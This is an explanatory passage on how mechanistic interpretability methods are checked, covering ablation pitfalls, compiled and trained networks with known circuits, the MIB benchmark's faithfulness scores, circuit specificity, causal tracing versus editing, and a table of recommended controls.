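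Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, ran the experiment on a small network that plays Space Invaders. Its average score was 337, compared with 148 for random moves and 175 when the researchers fed it noise instead of the game. Removing a neuron labelled 0 did little harm, but removing one of its 11 connections, a loop from the neuron back to itself, did more harm than any other single removal. The loop probably stops the neuron from sending harmful signals. Removing the whole neuron also removes those signals, so the loop is necessary only while the neuron is there.

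Neuron 0 ranked as the most important when its effect was averaged over many combinations of removals. Fakhar and Hilgetag conclude that single removals gave biased results. However, an evolutionary algorithm produced this network, so neither ranking could be checked against a known answer.

### Networks that run a known program

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that turns a short program into a transformer, so the correct explanation of the model is known in advance. The compiler converts each step of the program into an attention head or a block of neurons, gives each variable its own place in the residual stream, assigns the steps to layers and writes out the weights without any training.

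One of these transformers calculates what share of the letters so far are x's. It has four stages. The first neuron block marks every x with a 1 and every other letter with a 0, and the attention stage after it averages the marks. The other two stages do nothing, and exist only because the design must alternate between attention and neurons. A removal test should show that only the marking and averaging stages are necessary.

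Researchers score a method on such a network by using it to rank all the connections by importance. They then calculate the AUC, which here is the chance that a random connection from the true circuit ranks above a random one from outside it.

Compiled networks look very different from trained ones because most of their weights are zero. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) therefore trained 86 more realistic networks to follow known circuits, 85 of which came from Tracr programs. During training, they replaced the output of a part that should carry a given variable with its output on another input, and penalised the network unless its answer changed as the program's would. They also swapped the outputs of parts that should be idle and penalised any change in the answer. Without this second penalty, supposedly idle parts often affected the output.

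The researchers then compared five methods of finding circuits on 16 of the networks. ACDC, which tests connections by intervening on them, clearly beat a method that learns which components to keep. It also beat *attribution patching*, which uses gradients to estimate what each intervention would do. This result favours real interventions over estimates, but it may hold only for these networks, whose gradients were unusually small because of how they were trained.

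In a comparison on 16 networks, a version of attribution patching that averages several gradients did not differ significantly from ACDC. The researchers conclude that it is as good, but such a small comparison could easily miss a moderate difference.

The choice of replacement value mattered here too. With mean ablation, only parts of the known circuit affected the output, but with zero ablation, some parts outside it did as well. The InterpBench paper suggests that the circuits may not be entirely correct, and adds that many researchers consider zero ablation unreliable. Another possible explanation is that training penalises a part outside the circuit only if varying that part's output changes the model's output. Such a part can still add a constant that later layers need, which zero ablation removes. If so, both results are correct, and the "known" circuit contains the parts that carry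 information about the input but not every part the output depends on.

### The MIB benchmark

Most models have no known circuit, so Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, also score methods by how well their circuits imitate the full model. They keep the circuit, replace everything else with its output on an altered input, and measure m, the logit difference between the original input's answer and the altered input's answer. The circuit's *faithfulness* is

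f = (m(circuit) − m(nothing kept)) / (m(full model) − m(nothing kept))

If m is 4 for the full model, −2 with nothing kept and 2.5 for the circuit, f is 4.5/6, or 0.75. The researchers calculate f for circuits that range from 0.1% of the network's connections to all of them. The CMD score is the average distance between f and 1, and lower is better. The CPR score is the average of f, and higher is better.

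The next table gives the AUC on a network with a known circuit for indirect objects, and the CMD on three combinations of model and task.

| Method | Known circuit (AUC) | GPT-2, indirect objects (CMD) | Qwen-2.5, indirect objects (CMD) | Qwen-2.5, multiple choice (CMD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Replace each connection in turn | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
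| Attribution patching | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| Attribution patching, averaged gradients | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Information flow routes (no intervention) | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.60 |

A method would get a CMD of 0.75 if its circuits recovered nothing until they included more than half the network, because the largest partial circuit in the test has half the connections and the calculation draws a straight line from there to the full model. Random circuits recover almost nothing even at half size, so a CMD near zero is an achievement.

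Replacing each connection in turn is the closest of these methods to an ordinary ablation study. It scored best on GPT-2 but did much worse on Qwen-2.5, and it did worse than a random ranking on the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues offer two reasons. The method is so slow that they ran it on fewer examples, and it measures each connection separately, which may not predict the effect of replacing many together. The known-circuit result comes from a single network, so it suggests a problem with the method but doesn't establish one.

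The method that doesn't intervene, which looks for similarity between what one part writes and another reads, did nearly as well as attribution patching on the known circuit but much worse on the ordinary models. This supports using interventions, but less strongly than it seems to, because MIB scores ordinary models with the same kind of intervention that the best methods use. Mueller and colleagues make a similar point about replacement values. Circuits found by swapping in outputs from altered inputs scored higher than those found with averages or optimal constants, which is to be expected because the test also uses swaps.

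*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports results for eight newer methods. One team discarded connections whose estimated effect changed sign between samples of the data. The method's CMD for indirect objects was between 0.01 and 0.04 in four models, about level with the best earlier methods. But on multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1, its CMD was 0.45, compared with 0.09 for plain attribution patching.

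Another team averaged the scores of four methods and got the highest CPR for indirect objects in GPT-2, 2.43. Since the full model has an f of 1, these circuits favour the right answer much more strongly than the model they are supposed to explain. The same method had a CMD of 0.03. The two scores must come from different circuits, because circuits with an average f of 2.43 would have a CMD of at least 1.43. CPR measures how well a method finds the parts that help, but CMD is the better measure for explaining the model.

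Arad and colleagues list no scores for the new methods on models whose circuits are already known. The latest results therefore show progress in imitating a model's preferences under one kind of swap, but not in recovering a mechanism that researchers can check.

### Circuits that are necessary but not specific

A circuit that imitates the model on one task can consist largely of parts that every task needs. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani tested for this in five language models with two to four billion weights. They used six tasks: addition, true-or-false logic, identifying indirect objects, questions about the colours of objects, and an easy and a hard set of science questions.

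For each of 1,000 examples per task, they ranked the model's parts by estimated importance and kept the top 10%. The task's circuit was every part that appeared in at least half of these lists. They did this once with heads and neuron blocks as the parts and once with single neurons, and measured three properties:

- Consistency is the average share of an example's list that belongs to the task's circuit.
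- Necessity = (accuracy without a random control set − accuracy without the circuit) / intact accuracy
- The specificity gap is the accuracy a task loses without its own circuit, minus the average it loses without another task's circuit.

If a model gets 90% right when intact, 80% without the control set and 35% without the circuit, the necessity is (80 − 35)/90, or 0.5. The table shows the results for attribution patching with averaged gradients and for *relevance patching*, which replaces the gradient with a different backward calculation. Consistency is a median, and the other figures are averages.

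| Parts | Ranked by | Consistency | Necessity, zero ablation | Necessity, mean ablation | Gap in points, zero ablation | Gap in points, mean ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and blocks | Averaged gradients | 88.6% | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Heads and blocks | Relevance | 78.4% | 0.11 | 0.14 | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| Neurons | Averaged gradients | 3.9% | 0.49 | 0.49 | 29.4 | 36.1 |
| Neurons | Relevance | 4.5% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 26.8 | 30.7 |

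Circuits made of heads and blocks recur from example to example, but removing another task's circuit harms a task almost as much as removing its own. Removing a neuron circuit harms its own task far more than other tasks, but very few of the neurons listed for a single example belong to the task's circuit. Using mean ablation instead of zero ablation hardly changes either conclusion.

Specificity is low mainly because the larger circuits contain most of the model's neuron blocks. Gemma 2 2B has 26 blocks, and its typical list for an addition problem includes about 24 of them. Removing nearly every block would ruin performance on any task.

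This also casts doubt on the necessity of 0.56. Li and Subramani matched each control set to the circuit by number and type of part, and drew it from parts outside the circuit. But in Llama-3.2-3B, the lists for addition include all 28 neuron blocks, which leaves none for the control and makes a true match impossible. Some of the necessity measured for such circuits may only reflect that blocks matter more than heads. Neuron circuits don't have this problem, because hundreds of thousands of neurons remain for the control.

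Parts can also recur because the examples have the same wording. In Gemma 2 2B, Li and Subramani repeated the tests with learned *features*, patterns of activity that often correspond to a recognisable idea. Removing the 256 features that most indirect-object examples had in common left accuracy at 100%. Removing each example's own most important features made the right name far less probable. They conclude that the common features represent the sentence template and that the features that pick out the name vary between sentences.

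A model may rely on a part even if that part has low specificity. It may use the same neuron blocks for addition and for science questions, and Li and Subramani suggest that such reuse could help models generalise. But a circuit made of those blocks explains little about addition itself. In the one exception to the pattern, they set aside the parts that addition's circuit shared with another task's, and removing the rest reduced accuracy by 95% on addition and by 25% on the other tasks.

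### Where tracing finds a fact and where editing works

Researchers can also check a claim about where a model stores a fact by using it to edit the model. *Causal tracing*, the method behind the Eiffel Tower experiment on GPT-2 XL, disrupts the landmark's name with noise and then restores the normal activity of a few layers at a time. If restoring certain layers brings back the answer "Paris", researchers might infer that the model stores the fact there and that they should edit those layers to change the answer to "Rome".

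Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested this inference in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023). They compared the tracing results for each fact with how well an edit to each layer replaced that fact. The tracing results did not usefully indicate which layer to edit, and edits could succeed in layers where tracing had found little effect. When they tried other kinds of edit, such as erasing or strengthening a fact, the tracing results were related to success for only one kind, and even for that kind the choice of layer predicted success much better.

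One reply is that tracing and editing test different things. Suppose layer 10 supplies "Paris" and later layers pass it on. Tracing could correctly identify layer 10, yet an edit to layer 15 that replaces "Paris" with "Rome" would work just as well. Tracing could therefore still be right about the intact model, but the finding does show that a successful edit is poor evidence of where the fact was, and that researchers can't use tracing alone to choose which layer to edit.

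Another reply is that immediate success is too easy a test of an edit. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) edited the parts of a model that look up a fact, which they identified by what those parts compute as well as by their effect on the output. These edits held up better when the question took a different form or when somebody tried to retrain the old fact, and they had fewer side effects. Knowing where a fact is looked up may help make an edit robust, even if it isn't needed to change one answer. In Li and Subramani's results, many tasks use the same neuron blocks, which may explain why side effects are common.

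### Several explanations that pass the same tests

An explanation is *identifiable* if the evidence rules out every incompatible alternative. Suppose the repeated name comes first in every test sentence, as in "John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to". One researcher says a certain head carries the repeated name, and another says it carries the first name in the sentence. Both explanations predict the same result for every swap. Sentences that begin "Mary and John" but still repeat "John" would distinguish them.

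Testing every possible input doesn't always narrow the candidates to one explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) trained networks so small that they could list all the candidate explanations and test each one. They found several circuits that reproduced a network's behaviour, several valid interpretations of a single circuit, and several algorithms that matched the same network.

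Larger models show signs of this too. For the same task, Li and Subramani's two ranking methods produced neuron circuits that shared only 16% of their combined neurons, yet were about equally necessary (0.49 and 0.50). Both circuits may be partly right, since a network can need more than one set of neurons for a task. But someone who ran only one method could have presented its result as the only circuit.

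The risk grows when researchers have more freedom to fit an explanation to the network. To test whether a network runs a certain algorithm, they often look for a translation between the network's activity and the algorithm's variables. They then change a variable and check whether the network's answer changes as the algorithm predicts. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), Sutter, Minder and colleagues prove that, under reasonable assumptions, any network matches any algorithm if there is no limit on how complicated the translation can be. They even got perfect scores on this test from language models with random weights, using the task of identifying indirect objects. Those models can't do the task, so the scores came from the translation.

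An untrained network is a good control for this reason. Leavitt and Morcos describe how Adebayo and colleagues used one in 2018 to study *saliency maps*, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a classifier. Many methods produced nearly the same map after the researchers replaced all the classifier's weights with random ones. A simple edge-finding program produced similar maps without any classifier.

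Perturbation studies can also use an untrained model as a control. In Pythia-6.9B, for example, Kim and Lim's measure of dependence between neighbouring layers was already more than half its final size before training, so dependence of that size doesn't require anything the model learned.

### Checks and the errors they catch

These cases suggest a set of checks for anyone who claims that a model relies on certain parts.

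| Check | Error it catches |
|---|---|
| Remove random parts of the same number, type and layer | Mistaking general damage for a special role |
| Retest on inputs that played no role in choosing the parts | Choosing parts that looked important by chance |
| Use a continuous measure with room to fall | Missing damage because accuracy is already near chance |
| Measure unrelated tasks | Mistaking a general-purpose part for a specialised one |
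| Repeat with another replacement value | Mistaking a missing constant or an abnormal state for lost information |
| Apply the method to an untrained network | Crediting training with a result that the method or the architecture produces |
| Apply the method to a network with a known circuit | Trusting a method that finds the wrong parts |
| Predict the results of new interventions | Accepting one of several explanations that fit the old results |

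The first three rows follow the advice of *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026), which studies single heads in GPT-2 Small. Suppose that removing a chosen set of ten heads lowers accuracy by 30 points, and removing each of 99 random sets from the same layers lowers it by less. If the chosen set were no different from the others, it would have only a 1 in 100 chance of causing the largest drop.

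That calculation is valid only if the researcher chose the heads on other data. If none of GPT-2 Small's 144 heads matters for a task, and chance makes each measured effect vary with a standard deviation of one point, removing the head with the largest measured drop will still seem to lower performance by about 2.6 points, even though its average effect on new data will be zero.

The same paper warns about coding errors. Each head's result is separate only until the layer multiplies the results by its output weights and adds them together. Zeroing a slice of the numbers after that step removes part of every head's contribution, so the experiment no longer tests the head named in the report. Researchers can catch this error by checking that the other heads' contributions haven't changed.

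The Donkey Kong transistors would easily pass the first three checks, but measuring unrelated tasks would have exposed them. Two control games were too few, and no fixed number is enough. Controls that use the same operations as the target task make the check more demanding, so subtraction is a better control for an addition circuit than a question about colours.

Predicting the effect of a new intervention is the hardest check to pass by accident, as long as the researcher writes down the prediction first. For example, a researcher who thinks a backup hides the effect of removing a head can predict that removing the head and its backup together will do a lot of damage. Researchers can test COAR numerically in the same way, by checking its predictions for the removal of sets of parts that were not used to fit it. A prediction can also be about new inputs, such as the sentences that begin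 "Mary and John".
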